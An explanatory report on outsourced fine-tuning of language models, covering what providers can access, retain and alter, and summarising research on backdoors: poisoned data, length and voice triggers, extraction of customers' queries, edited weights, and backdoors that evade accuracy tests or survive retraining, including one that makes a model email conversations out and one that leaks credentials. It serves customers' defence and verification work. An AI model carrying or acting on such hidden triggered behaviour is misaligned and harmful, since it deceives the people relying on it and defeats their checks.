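# Outsourced fine-tuning: what the provider can change and what the customer can check

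## How outsourced fine-tuning works and where trust enters

Fine-tuning means training an already trained AI model further on a smaller set of examples so that it does a particular job better. It changes some or all of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up a language model. The model it starts from is called the base model. Organisations in fields such as healthcare and finance mostly adapt an existing open model because training one from scratch is impractical for them. Fine-tuning still requires expensive chips and people who can run the software, so some organisations pay another company to do it, as *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains.

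In outsourced fine-tuning, a customer sends data and instructions to a provider, which trains the model and returns either the model or only access to it. The customer does not see the training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs Through Backdooring* (Zhang, Pal and colleagues, 2024) notes that, in the extreme case, a provider could send every customer the same unmodified base model and claim to have fine-tuned it.

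A hypothetical insurer has 20,000 old claim letters, each with the assessment a claims handler wrote, and wants a model that reads new letters and drafts their assessments. It picks an open model with 8 billion weights, one whose weight files anyone can download, and hires a provider to fine-tune it. We first assume that the provider is honest.

### An honest job, from order to evaluation

The job starts with a specification, an agreement on exactly what the provider will run. In *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a proposed system for auditing such jobs, the specification includes the base model's name, its exact revision, a fingerprint of its weights, the adapter settings (explained below) and the hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the learning rate. Su and colleagues also want the order of the examples, the random seeds and the number format fixed before training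 begins.

Real orders can specify much less. An example in OpenAI's documentation names a base model and a training file, and in the reply the batch size, the learning-rate multiplier and the number of passes through the data are all set to "auto". A customer who orders this way accepts in advance whatever settings the provider picks, and so has little to check the finished run against.

The fingerprint in the specification is a hash commitment. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string (64 characters for the widely used SHA-256), and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that give the same string. The insurer computes the string for its 20,000 letters, in a fixed order, and hands it over before work begins. If either side later produces a version with a letter added or changed, the strings will not match. A hash identifies the base model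 in the same way. But a match shows only that two files are identical. The provider could hold the right dataset and never train on it, and Xia and colleagues warn that a valid hash does not certify that anyone ran the computation.

The customer then uploads the letters, and the provider's software trains the model on them in steps. Each step uses a batch of 16 letters, so one pass through the data, called an epoch, takes 20,000 / 16 = 1,250 steps.

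A step begins with the forward pass: the model reads a letter and, for each successive word or word fragment (token) of the handler's assessment, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss then condenses the model's errors into one number:

L = − Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the letter and yₜ is the token that the handler actually wrote at position t. A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. From the loss the software computes the gradient, which contains one slope for every trained weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Last, the optimizer moves each weight a small distance against its slope. In the simplest form, with θₖ for the weights at step k, gₖ for the gradient and η for the learning rate, the update rule is

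θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η gₖ

Most of the systems discussed here use a refinement called AdamW. For every trained weight it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. Leaving out a correction that matters mainly in the first steps, the rule becomes

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ( mₖ / (√vₖ + ε) + λ θₖ )

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero and λ pulls the weights gently towards zero. The averages carry traces of earlier batches, so the result of step 900 depends on more than the weights at step 899 and the sixteen letters in hand. Anyone who later wants to check step 900 needs the averages too.

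Full fine-tuning applies this rule to all 8 billion weights. The cheaper alternative is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. LoRA leaves each of the base model's weight matrices W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product the software adds to it:

W′ = W + BA

For a 4096 × 4096 matrix and a rank of 16, B holds 4096 × 16 numbers and A holds 16 × 4096. Together they hold 131,072 trained numbers, 0.78% of the 16,777,216 in the full matrix. For other shapes, *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) gives the general count as r(d_in + d_out) instead of d_in × d_out, where r is the rank. In practice, BA is also multiplied by a fixed scaling factor. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is exactly the base model before the first step.

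The matrices B and A for all the adapted layers form the adapter. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues used this method to cut the saved file from 350 GB to 35 MB and the memory needed during training from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. BA can change W only along 16 independent directions, but on the tasks they tried, this restriction reduced quality little or not at all. A small adapter can still change a model's behaviour a good deal.

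The provider saves a checkpoint at intervals. The weights are enough for using the model, but not for resuming the run or repeating part of it. For that purpose, Xia and colleagues store the adapter, both AdamW averages, the state of the random-number generator, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the step counters and the position in the dataset. If any of these is missing, the continued run can produce different weights.

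In the evaluation that follows, the provider reports how the loss fell during training, and the insurer tries the model on letters it had kept back. The loss figures come from the provider, though, and a provider that never ran the training could make up plausible ones.

### What the customer receives

How much the insurer can examine afterwards depends on how the provider delivers the model. The insurer can read the model's weights if it has white-box access, but with black-box access it can only send the model inputs and look at the outputs.

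| Delivery | What the insurer holds | What it can inspect | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | All 8 billion numbers, about 16 GB at two bytes each | Every weight, the difference from the public base model, and behaviour on its own machines | How the weights came about |
| Adapter | B and A, about 0.26 MB for each 4096 × 4096 matrix | Every number in the adapter and the layers it touches, on a base model that the insurer downloads itself | How the adapter came about |
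| API access only | The name of a model to which it can send requests | The answers | The weights, the difference from the base model, and which model produced an answer |

If the provider delivers an adapter, the insurer can download the base model from its publisher, check the hash and attach the adapter itself, so the provider cannot alter the base weights in the delivered product. With full weights, the insurer has to compare the files to check that the base weights weren't altered.

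All of these forms exist commercially. Nebius, a cloud company, lets customers choose between LoRA and full fine-tuning (*Create a fine-tuning job*) and download the resulting checkpoints (*How to fine-tune your custom model*). OpenAI returns the name of a tuned model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that customers don't get the weights of proprietary models such as GPT and Gemini because the owners keep them confidential, so both the training and the later use happen on the provider's machines.

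OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. Since May 7, 2026, it has accepted no training jobs from organisations that had not fine-tuned before. Existing active customers can start new jobs only through January 6, 2027, according to the notice quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Tuned models stay available until OpenAI deprecates their base models, so some customers will still rely on models they cannot inspect after the training service closes.

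### The BadNets scenario

The security problem in its present form dates from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which described what it called the outsourced training attack. A user sends a trainer the design of a neural network and a training set, and the trainer returns the weights. The user, who does not fully trust the trainer, tests the network on images the trainer has never seen and accepts it if the accuracy reaches a target. Gu and colleagues let the trainer do anything to the training, including setting weights by hand, and asked whether a dishonest trainer could pass the test and still control the network.

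A provider could add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input meets a secret condition called the trigger. In a simple demonstration, researchers used a network that reads handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner of the image as the trigger. They tested all 90 ways of making one digit pass for another. On images without the pixel, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without the backdoor. On images with the pixel, the network gave the attacker's chosen answer at least 99.9% of the time.

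The more realistic case was a detector for American traffic signs, with a backdoor triggered by a sticker the size of a Post-it note. Gu and colleagues built three versions, each with a different sticker, and each misread more than 90% of the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the network without a backdoor.

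Those averages don't show a larger drop on clean speed-limit signs. The honest network recognised 88.3% of them, while the version with a picture of a bomb as its sticker recognised only 76.3%. A user with an honest network for comparison might well have noticed the drop, but someone who outsources the training normally doesn't have one, and the user in this scenario checks only whether overall accuracy meets the required threshold.

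The scenario applies to language models with little change. The survey *Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Models* (2024) describes two threat models for fine-tuning, one in which customers outsource the customisation and one in which they tune a model themselves. A backdoored model would assess the insurer's claims competently unless a letter contained a certain phrase, in which case it would recommend payment. The letters the insurer kept back for testing do not contain the phrase, so the model would pass the test.

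### Careless, cost-cutting, compromised and malicious providers

A fine-tuning run can differ from what the customer ordered for largely unrelated reasons. Each produces different evidence, so the customer needs to know which one they are checking for.

A careless provider might load last year's revision of the base model by mistake, or leave on a default setting that cuts long letters off halfway. The provider isn't hiding anything, so the logs are accurate and someone who reads them can find the error.

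A cost-cutting provider wants to be paid for computing it doesn't do. Jin and colleagues imagine a client who pays for three epochs over 100,000 examples but gets one epoch over 50,000, a sixth of the work. The resulting model is still good enough to pass rough checks. This provider will falsify its records if it has to, but it doesn't care what the model does for the insurer. A decent chance of getting caught and a penalty larger than the saving should be enough to deter it.

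A provider is compromised when the company means well but an intruder or employee does not. In another scenario from Jin and colleagues, an employee adds backdoor examples to the training set and removes them after training. The dataset on the provider's disk is then the correct one, and the company's assurances, though sincere, are worth very little.

A malicious provider wants the model to have hidden behaviour. It may know every check the customer plans to make, and it has reason to carry out the ordinary training properly, because a model that performs well attracts less suspicion. Evidence that the provider did this training properly is therefore only weak evidence that it added no hidden behaviour, though the same evidence is quite reassuring when the concern is a provider cutting costs.

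### Three questions that are easy to run together

When the insurer asks whether it can trust the result, it could be asking whether the provider ran the agreed training, whether the model is safe to use, or whether the model now answering its requests is the one the training produced. A check that answers one of these questions can leave the others unanswered.

One way to check whether the provider ran the agreed training is to repeat it and compare the resulting weights, but two runs that follow the same specification can end in slightly different weights. As Su and colleagues explain, computers round when they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and different chips add in different orders. Either the specification must also dictate the hardware and software closely enough to make the runs identical, or the comparison must allow for small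 differences, and a dishonest provider can try to keep its changes small enough to pass.

Safety is a separate matter, because a job executed exactly as specified can still produce a bad model. Gu and colleagues retrained part of their backdoored detector for American signs on clean images of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The new network scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, while a network retrained from a clean detector scored 72.7% and 70.2%. If the insurer's base model has a backdoor, or someone slipped bad examples into the 20,000 letters before the insurer computed their hash, a provider that follows instructions exactly will still build on them. Xia and colleagues say their audit cannot catch harmful data that the customer has itself committed to. Conversely, a provider that does only a sixth of the training defrauds the customer, but the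 resulting model may be no more dangerous than the base model.

The insurer can verify which model is answering if it holds the weights and runs them on its own machines, but with API access it has to trust the provider. Jin and colleagues note that a provider could train the model faithfully and then serve the base model, or a smaller, cheaper copy, under the tuned model's name. It could also do this for only some requests, so a successful check in March is very weak evidence about an answer in June.

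## What the provider can see and reach

The provider can normally read the insurer's 20,000 letters during training. Encryption protects them in transit and on disk, but the training software needs them in readable form and normally runs on machines the provider controls. The insurer therefore has to trust the provider with the contents. Services differ a good deal in what they keep afterwards and what data or access the customer can delete or cut off.

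### Training data

Amazon Bedrock, AWS's cloud service for running and tuning models, reads the training files from the customer's own cloud storage using a permission the customer grants, according to AWS's *Model customization access and security*. Bedrock stores none of this data after the job finishes, according to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*. OpenAI keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they reach an expiry date the customer has set. Together AI, which hosts and tunes open models, keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them.

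Fireworks, another host of open models, describes three options in *Secure Training*. The insurer can upload its letters to Fireworks and delete them after the job. It can also leave them in its own cloud storage, where Fireworks reads them during training without keeping a copy. With the Training API, the letters stay on the insurer's machines and Fireworks receives only batches of tokens. The tokens are still the insurer's data, as Fireworks acknowledges, because anyone with the model's tokenizer can turn them back into words.

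The insurer can withdraw the provider's access to its storage the day the job ends, but it can't retrieve a copy that someone has already made or confirm from outside that no copy exists.

Some services let the customer control the encryption key for stored files. The provider can then decrypt the files only while the customer permits it. AWS offers this for tuned models in Bedrock, and customers can see Bedrock's requests for the key in an activity log. They cannot audit the use of the default keys, which AWS owns. Because AWS also runs the key service, this control probably protects better against misuse inside Bedrock than against misuse by AWS as a company. Fireworks accepts keys held at AWS, Google Cloud or Azure, so a company other than the provider holds the key.

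Providers mostly rule out training their own models on customers' data or leave it off by default. OpenAI and Together AI do it only if the customer opts in, and Fireworks promises never to do it. The *Service Terms of Use* for Tinker, Thinking Machines Lab's training service, were last updated in January 2026 and also rule out such training. However, they let the company anonymise personal data and process the result for its own purposes, and it isn't clear how far that permission extends.

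The same terms forbid customers to upload health, financial and other sensitive data. Claim letters are full of health and financial details, so the insurer would have to remove this information before uploading the letters under the standard terms, or negotiate a separate enterprise agreement.

### Base weights, training code and graders

The customer cannot revoke the provider's access to the base weights, which are either public or held by the model's owner. The provider decides which base models it offers. Thinking Machines Lab reserves the right to remove one at any time, which could be a problem if the insurer wants to repeat its run next year.

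In managed tuning, the provider writes and runs the training code, and the customer only chooses among the available settings. With Fireworks' Training API, the insurer itself runs the training loop, the program that picks each batch and decides when to update the weights, while Fireworks' machines do the forward pass and compute the gradients. The insurer therefore knows which letters it sent and in what order, but it can't see what the remote machines did with them.

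Reinforcement fine-tuning also needs a grader, which is a program or another model that scores the answers the model writes to a prompt. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The rule that turns an answer into a score is called the reward function. An insurer's reward function might contain its real criteria for paying claims, and a fraudster who had it could write claim letters that meet those criteria.

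For these jobs, Fireworks lets customers delete their own prompts, but they have to ask the company to delete the answers the model generated during training. An insurer that runs its own training loop can score the answers on its own systems, without giving the provider its grader.

### Logs and checkpoints

OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs can contain prompts and responses. The company keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if required by law or needed to protect its services or other people. Fireworks keeps its logs for 30 days and deletes them earlier on request. Thinking Machines Lab may review customer content, by software or by hand, to check that customers are following its terms, so the contract allows an employee to read the insurer's letters for that purpose.

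A checkpoint that Tinker saves for resuming a run includes the optimizer's averages as well as the weights. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Manage Checkpoints*, it stays on the service until the customer deletes it or it reaches an expiry date the customer has set. Fireworks deletes intermediate checkpoints after 30 days. The owner of a Tinker run can also publish a checkpoint, which lets other Tinker users load it, so a careless command at the insurer could expose the model.

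Quick deletion can hurt the customer. Re-examining step 900 requires a checkpoint from before it, and a provider that deletes checkpoints after 30 days will no longer have one if the insurer first notices odd behaviour in the third month. The insurer should save its own copies where the service allows downloads.

Deletion on request can also be incomplete. Thinking Machines Lab's terms require confidential information to be returned or destroyed, but exempt copies in ordinary backups. When the contract ends, the customer normally has 30 days to export its content. After that, the company may delete the content but doesn't have to. It must delete or return personal data if the customer asks in writing.

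### The delivered model and later queries

Together AI and Tinker let customers download the tuned checkpoint. OpenAI's customers can't download theirs, as Stanford's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025) points out, so OpenAI decides how long a tuned model remains available.

OpenAI's phase-out of self-serve fine-tuning shows why this matters. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the service closed to newcomers on May 7, 2026. On July 2, 2026, it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The final cut-off is January 6, 2027.

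A tuned model lasts only as long as its base model. On October 23, 2026, OpenAI is due to shut down tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini, six months after announcing the date. Customers who rely on these models can't move the weights to another host. They have to tune a different model, and they need to have kept their dataset to do so.

A provider that hosts the finished model also receives every new letter. At 200 letters per working day, the insurer would send another 20,000 in about five months, so later queries can soon outnumber the training data. By default, Fireworks holds prompts and answers only in temporary memory. For new organisations, Together AI stores them only if the organisation turns storage on, and it may then use them to improve its products. It always keeps usage records such as token counts and times.

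OpenAI offers zero data retention only to customers it approves, and the setting doesn't cover fine-tuning. Even an approved customer's training files and job records stay with OpenAI until the customer deletes them. If the insurer downloads the weights and runs the model on its own machines, the provider sees none of its queries.

### Four arrangements compared

| | Proprietary model behind an API | Managed tuning of an open model | Low-level training API | Outside engineers in the customer's systems |
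|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | OpenAI | Together AI | Thinking Machines Lab (Tinker) | Individual contract |
| How long the provider keeps training data | Until the customer deletes it | Until the customer deletes it | As long as the service needs it; personal data until the customer asks for deletion | No copy needed outside the customer's systems |
| Use for the provider's own training | Only if the customer opts in | Only if the customer opts in | Excluded, apart from the clause on anonymised data | As the contract allows |
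| Staff access | Human review of flagged content in some cases | Not covered in its guides to retention and privacy | Manual review allowed | Whatever the customer's accounts permit |
| Other companies involved | Sub-processors, including Cloudflare for US and EU regional traffic | The open model's author receives no requests | Google Cloud, Cloudflare, WorkOS, and OpenAI for moderation | The engineers' employer and any subcontractors |
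| Downloadable weights | No | Yes | Yes, for open models | The customer already holds them |
| What the customer can cut off | Stored files and future queries | Stored files, checkpoints it has moved elsewhere, and future queries | Stored checkpoints and future queries | The engineers' accounts |

Renting a machine gives the customer more control than using a training API, because the customer installs all the software. The machine's owner does not need to keep a dataset or a training log, but it controls the hardware and, without special protection, could copy the data that passes through the machine.

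An outside engineer's access depends almost entirely on the permissions the customer grants. An engineer who can read the letters and overwrite the weight files can do much of what a managed provider could, until the customer closes the account. The customer's own systems can at least record what the engineer did.

### How a tuned model leaks its training data

Deleting the dataset doesn't remove its contents from the model. Training lowers the loss by making the exact words of the examples more probable, and after several epochs the model can give each token in some passages a probability close to 1. If the model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.5, the chance that it reproduces the whole passage is 0.5⁵⁰, less than one in a thousand trillion. At 0.99 per token, the chance is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%.

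AWS warns that tuned models can reproduce some of their training data. A checkpoint left on a provider's disk may therefore still contain parts of the training data after the provider has deleted the dataset, and the finished model can reveal them to users who never had access to it. AWS advises customers to remove confidential information before training. A customer who finds some afterwards should delete the model, clean the data and train again.

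### Extraction by the base model's publisher

Someone can also cause this leakage on purpose. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, ICLR 2026) studies an attack by the publisher of an open base model, the organisation that trained and released it. The publisher may have no dealings with the fine-tuning provider, so an insurer that picks an honest provider is still exposed if the base model came with a backdoor.

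In the attack, the publisher trains the model before release to repeat user queries from its training data whenever it receives a secret instruction. The customer then fine-tunes the model as usual. When the publisher later sends the secret instruction to the tuned model, the replies contain queries from the customer's dataset. The publisher only needs to send prompts and read the replies, and doesn't need access to the dataset or the tuned weights.

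Zhang and colleagues tried this on four models with 3 to 32 billion weights (Qwen2.5-7B and 32B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B). They fine-tuned the models for five epochs on 5,000 examples, either from Dolly, a set of general instructions, or from a set that adds finance questions to general instructions. Almost none of the queries in these examples had appeared in the publisher's training data.

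In the best result under practical conditions, the attack recovered 76.3% of the 5,000 queries word for word, or about 3,800. The attacker didn't know the dataset and used public data to guess the queries' opening words. When the researchers assumed the attacker knew every opening word and how many queries began with it, the figure rose to 94.9% for Qwen2.5-32B.

Both numbers are maximums, and larger models leaked more than smaller ones. In a more modest test, with 15,000 replies from Qwen2.5-7B tuned on Dolly, the attack recovered 39.6% of the queries. It still recovered 5.0%, or around 250 queries, from the same model without a backdoor.

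The publisher also has to reach the tuned model. Together AI states that publishers of the open models it hosts receive none of its customers' requests, so a publisher would have to use the customer's product like any other user. It could do that with a public chatbot but not with a tool that only the insurer's claims handlers can open. An operator who watches its traffic might well notice the attack, too, because the researchers drew 2,000 replies for each opening word they kept, which means up to 100,000 requests for 50 opening words.

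Several obvious defences did little. The attack worked about as well when the customer used LoRA. Training for longer strengthened the attack. On average, the share of a reply that matched a real query from its first word onwards rose from 10.5% after one epoch to 62.9% after ten. The customer also could not reliably find the backdoor by asking the model for its training data in ordinary English. This gave some sign of a backdoor if the secret instruction was also in ordinary English, but almost none if it was a nonsense phrase.

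Differential privacy, which limits the influence of each example and adds noise during training, did stop the leak, but it made the model much worse. Accuracy on a test of mathematics problems fell from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6%, depending on the strength of the protection.

The attack depends on the training loss covering the queries as well as the answers, which is the default in TRL, a widely used training library from Hugging Face. When Zhang and colleagues left the queries out of the loss, the average match fell from 29.8% to 5.2%, lower than for a model without a backdoor.

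The loss formula given earlier covers only the handler's assessment, so a provider that follows it would largely protect the letters from this attack. The library's default does not give this protection, so the insurer should write this setting into the job specification. The model could still memorise the assessments in the ordinary way, because it trains on them. Zhang and colleagues left for later work the question of whether a backdoor could also extract the assessments.

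## What the provider can change in the model

The access that lets a provider read the insurer's letters also lets it alter the model it trains on them. It can do this at any point in the job, from choosing the base model to answering the insurer's requests a year later. The table follows the order of the job, and its last column concerns the check the insurer is most likely to run, which is to measure the model's accuracy on letters withheld from the provider.

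| Deviation | Likely motive | Effect on the insurer | Would accuracy reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different base model | Cheaper training, a mistake, or a base that already has a backdoor | Weaker assessments of unusual claims, or hidden behaviour | Only if the substitute is clearly weaker |
| Added or altered training data | Control over the answers to certain letters | Wrong assessments when a trigger appears | Rarely |
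| Skipped steps | Cheaper training | Weaker assessments, mostly of rare kinds of claim | Only if the shortfall is large |
| Changed settings or data order | Cheaper training, or help in hiding a backdoor | Anything from slightly worse answers to a backdoor | Only if general quality falls |
| Weights edited after training | Hidden behaviour that leaves the training records clean, or cheaper hosting if the edit compresses the model | A backdoor or weaker refusals | Rarely |
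| Another model served | Cheaper answers, or control over particular ones | Assessments from a model the insurer never tested | Not if the provider switches after the test |

Jin and colleagues describe a provider that starts from a weaker base model or switches to a smaller one partway through. How easily the insurer would notice depends on what it receives. If it receives the full weights, it can count the layers and would easily spot a smaller model. If it receives an adapter trained on the wrong revision of the base model, the adapter would still attach to the insurer's own copy of the right revision and would probably work less well. If it gets only API access, it has no weights to inspect.

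A provider can fine-tune the wrong base model even if it is the right size. Many people download "abliterated" models, which are open models edited so that they no longer refuse requests. ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* (2026) reports that such versions exist for most popular open models. A careless engineer who picked one as the base might return a model that drafts assessments perfectly well, so testing it on that task would not reveal the mistake. In joint guidance quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations to establish where a model came from before testing it, because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves."

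Skipped steps are hard to spot because a partly trained model is often nearly as good. Suppose a faithful run would have scored 90% on the kept-back letters and a shortened one scores 87%. If the insurer kept back 200 letters, luck alone can move a score by about 4 points either way, so the insurer couldn't tell the two apart. To catch a 3-point gap four times out of five, it would need roughly 840 letters and would have to know that 90% was achievable.

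*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that, at the extreme, reordering the training data is enough to create a backdoor. Every letter would still be genuine, and the hash of the dataset would still match.

A provider could run all 3,750 steps of a three-epoch job correctly, keep accurate logs and then change the finished model file. The training records wouldn't show the edit, which can be small. In an attack called BadEngram, which Help Net Security also describes, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's weights. In a model with 8 billion weights, that would be about 1.6 million. BadEngram targets a built-in memory that only some newer models have, so it wouldn't work on every base model.

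The delivered file can also be dangerous before anyone uses the model. Companies have often distributed models in Pickle, a format that can run arbitrary code when someone loads the file. The insurer can avoid this risk by insisting on a format that can store only numbers, not code.

A provider that hosts the model can control its answers without a backdoor. Jin and colleagues note that it can alter individual answers directly, or save computation by returning a stored answer when a new letter resembles an earlier one. A backdoor is more useful to someone who will lose access to the model, such as an employee about to leave or a provider that hands the weights over to the customer.

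### Why control of training matters

Someone who can only poison data has much less control over the model than the provider. For example, a contractor who wrote a few hundred of the insurer's assessments might want to plant a backdoor. The contractor can't set the learning rate or the number of epochs, can't change the weights after training, and has to write examples that won't look suspicious to the insurer's staff.

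As Jia and colleagues point out, the provider can add as many poisoned examples as it likes, because it never has to reveal what it trained on. This makes several established defences useless, because they search the training data for suspicious examples. The provider can also use attacks that require changes to the training procedure, which an attacker who can only poison the data can't make. In tests by Jia and colleagues, changing one ordinary setting was enough to get a backdoor past Neural Cleanse, a widely studied detector.

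An experiment at Imperial College London gives an idea of how much difference this control makes. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) put backdoors into speech models so that one person's natural voice acted as the trigger. Using the speech-to-text model Whisper-medium, they compared a method that first changed the training objective with one that only altered the data, and gave each 10,000 training steps.

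When the backdoor had to reverse the meaning of what the target said by adding or removing a "not", it succeeded on 35.0% of suitable recordings with the changed objective and 12.6% with altered data alone. The two methods succeeded about equally often when the backdoor only had to replace the transcript with a fixed phrase, but the changed objective made the backdoor harder to notice. With the changed objective, the model got 4.2% of words wrong in ordinary audiobook recordings, compared with 5.4% for altered data alone, and it never produced the phrase for other speakers, compared with 2.5% of the time for altered data alone.

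These results come from one model and one target voice, but they suggest that experiments that only poison the data understate what a provider could do.

### How few examples a backdoor needs

Even an attacker who can only poison the training data needs few poisoned examples. The largest experiment on this concerned pretraining, the first long training run on general text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights each. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text so that the models would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

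The measure of the effect was perplexity, which rises as text gets harder to predict. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor. The 250 documents worked as well on the largest model as on the smallest, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text and the documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data.

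Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data. The number of poisoned examples largely determined how often the backdoor worked, and the amount of clean data had little effect. The insurer therefore can't count on weakening a backdoor by sending more clean letters.

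Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, though. Anthropic cautioned that the same pattern might not hold for more complex behaviours, such as backdoors in code, according to a passage quoted in Briefly's *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*.

Later work covers more elaborate behaviours. In Wen, Russinovich and colleagues' *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger depends only on the length of the input, not its wording. With 90 poisoned examples, the backdoor made models put a news article in the attacker's chosen category 91.4% of the time on average. A clean model would choose that category about a quarter of the time, so the effect is somewhat smaller than the figure suggests.

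Accuracy on inputs without the trigger hardly changed. For Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, it was 91.0% with one version of the backdoor and 91.7% without the backdoor. Accuracy fell more on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about 5.6 percentage points. When the researchers trained only a LoRA adapter, the backdoor succeeded 100% of the time at every adapter size they tried, compared with 96.9% for full fine-tuning.

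Wen and colleagues also built a backdoor that could go off without an attacker's help. Once a conversation grew long enough, the model would try to email it to an outsider. It produced a request containing the correct conversation text in 75% of 32 trials with the longest conversations, and in 1% of 100 trials with short ones. An insurer that tests the model on letters of every length might set off such a trigger by accident, but is much less likely to happen upon a secret phrase.

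Evidence about code comes mostly from demonstrations. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, used ten poisoned examples to make an open-weight model write code that attackers could exploit. It took her about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones, Digital Trends reported in July 2026. Digital Trends called the result reliable but didn't name the model or give a success rate, so the result is hard to compare with the other experiments.

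ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to put a backdoor into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. It then ran the model through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. When the trigger appeared, the model handed over a project's credentials. This shows that such a theft can work from start to finish, but a single recorded run can't show how often it would succeed.

AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports that a researcher put the same backdoor into five open-weight models with one small fine-tune each. The backdoor worked the same way in every model he checked. The trigger was a kind of context that the models recognised from many small cues, so nobody could find it by searching for a suspicious string.

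Some backdoors, however, are easy to notice. Krčo and colleagues used two minutes of real speech and some synthetic speech to make Whisper-medium output their fixed phrase for 90.2% of the target's recordings. With four other targets, the average ranged from 49.9% to 67.7%. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a language model that also accepts audio, produced the phrase for 26% of recordings from an unrelated test set, and its word error rate on that set rose from 5.9% to 30.9%. Any customer who tried that model on ordinary speech would have noticed that something was wrong.

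A compromised model can also affect other systems that use its output. Krčo and colleagues trained Whisper-medium to add a money-transfer instruction to the target's transcripts, which it did for 93.2% of recordings. They then gave a sample of those transcripts to uncompromised AI agents in a simulated bank, and 48% to 82% of them led to the transfer, depending on the agent. An insurer that transcribes claims made by phone could have the same problem, even if the model that assesses the claims is uncompromised.

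### Retraining on clean data

A common suggestion is to train the delivered model a little more on data the customer trusts, in the hope that this will overwrite any backdoor. The evidence is mixed. The backdoor in Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign detector partly survived retraining on Swedish signs. Krčo and colleagues retrained two of their models on three clean datasets, with these results:

| Model and target speaker | Backdoor success before | After parliamentary speech | After celebrity interviews without the target | After celebrity interviews with the target |
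|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, speaker A | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Whisper-medium, speaker B | 66.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, speaker A | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, speaker B | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

Retraining on any of the datasets tested almost eliminated the backdoor in Whisper. In MetaBackdoor, however, the backdoor still succeeded about 40% of the time after retraining. Wen and colleagues had trained a coding model to reveal its hidden instructions when the input was long enough, then fine-tuned it to classify news articles. It classified them about as well as a model with no backdoor (91.55% compared with 91.68%), so nobody could tell from its score that the backdoor remained.

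A backdoor can survive further training because the optimizer changes weights only to lower the loss on the examples it has. If none of them contains the trigger and the model already answers them well, the gradients are small and the training does not directly correct the hidden behaviour. That behaviour weakens only to the extent that it relies on weights the new training happens to change.

In the Whisper experiment, the retraining and the backdoor both concerned speech recognition, the task Whisper was built for. The retraining rewarded accurate transcripts, and the backdoor made the model write a false one. Retraining a coding model to sort news articles has much less to do with whether it reveals its instructions. This probably explains part of the difference between the two results.

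Qwen2.5-Omni 3B was retrained on the same clean speech as Whisper and still kept much of its backdoor in several cases, so the retraining data can't explain all of the difference in backdoor survival. The type of model seems to matter too. A general language model with audio input may be better able to keep a hidden behaviour separate from ordinary transcription, but nobody has established that this is the reason. Krčo and colleagues retrained models for only two target speakers, and Wen and colleagues report only one backdoor and one new task, so the insurer can't use either result to estimate a survival rate for its own model.

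How long a backdoor survives further training also depends on how it was planted. Souly and colleagues took three models that switched from English to German when a trigger appeared and trained them on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. All three backdoors worked almost perfectly at first, but they faded at different speeds. A malicious provider could therefore test several versions and deliver the one whose backdoor lasts longest.

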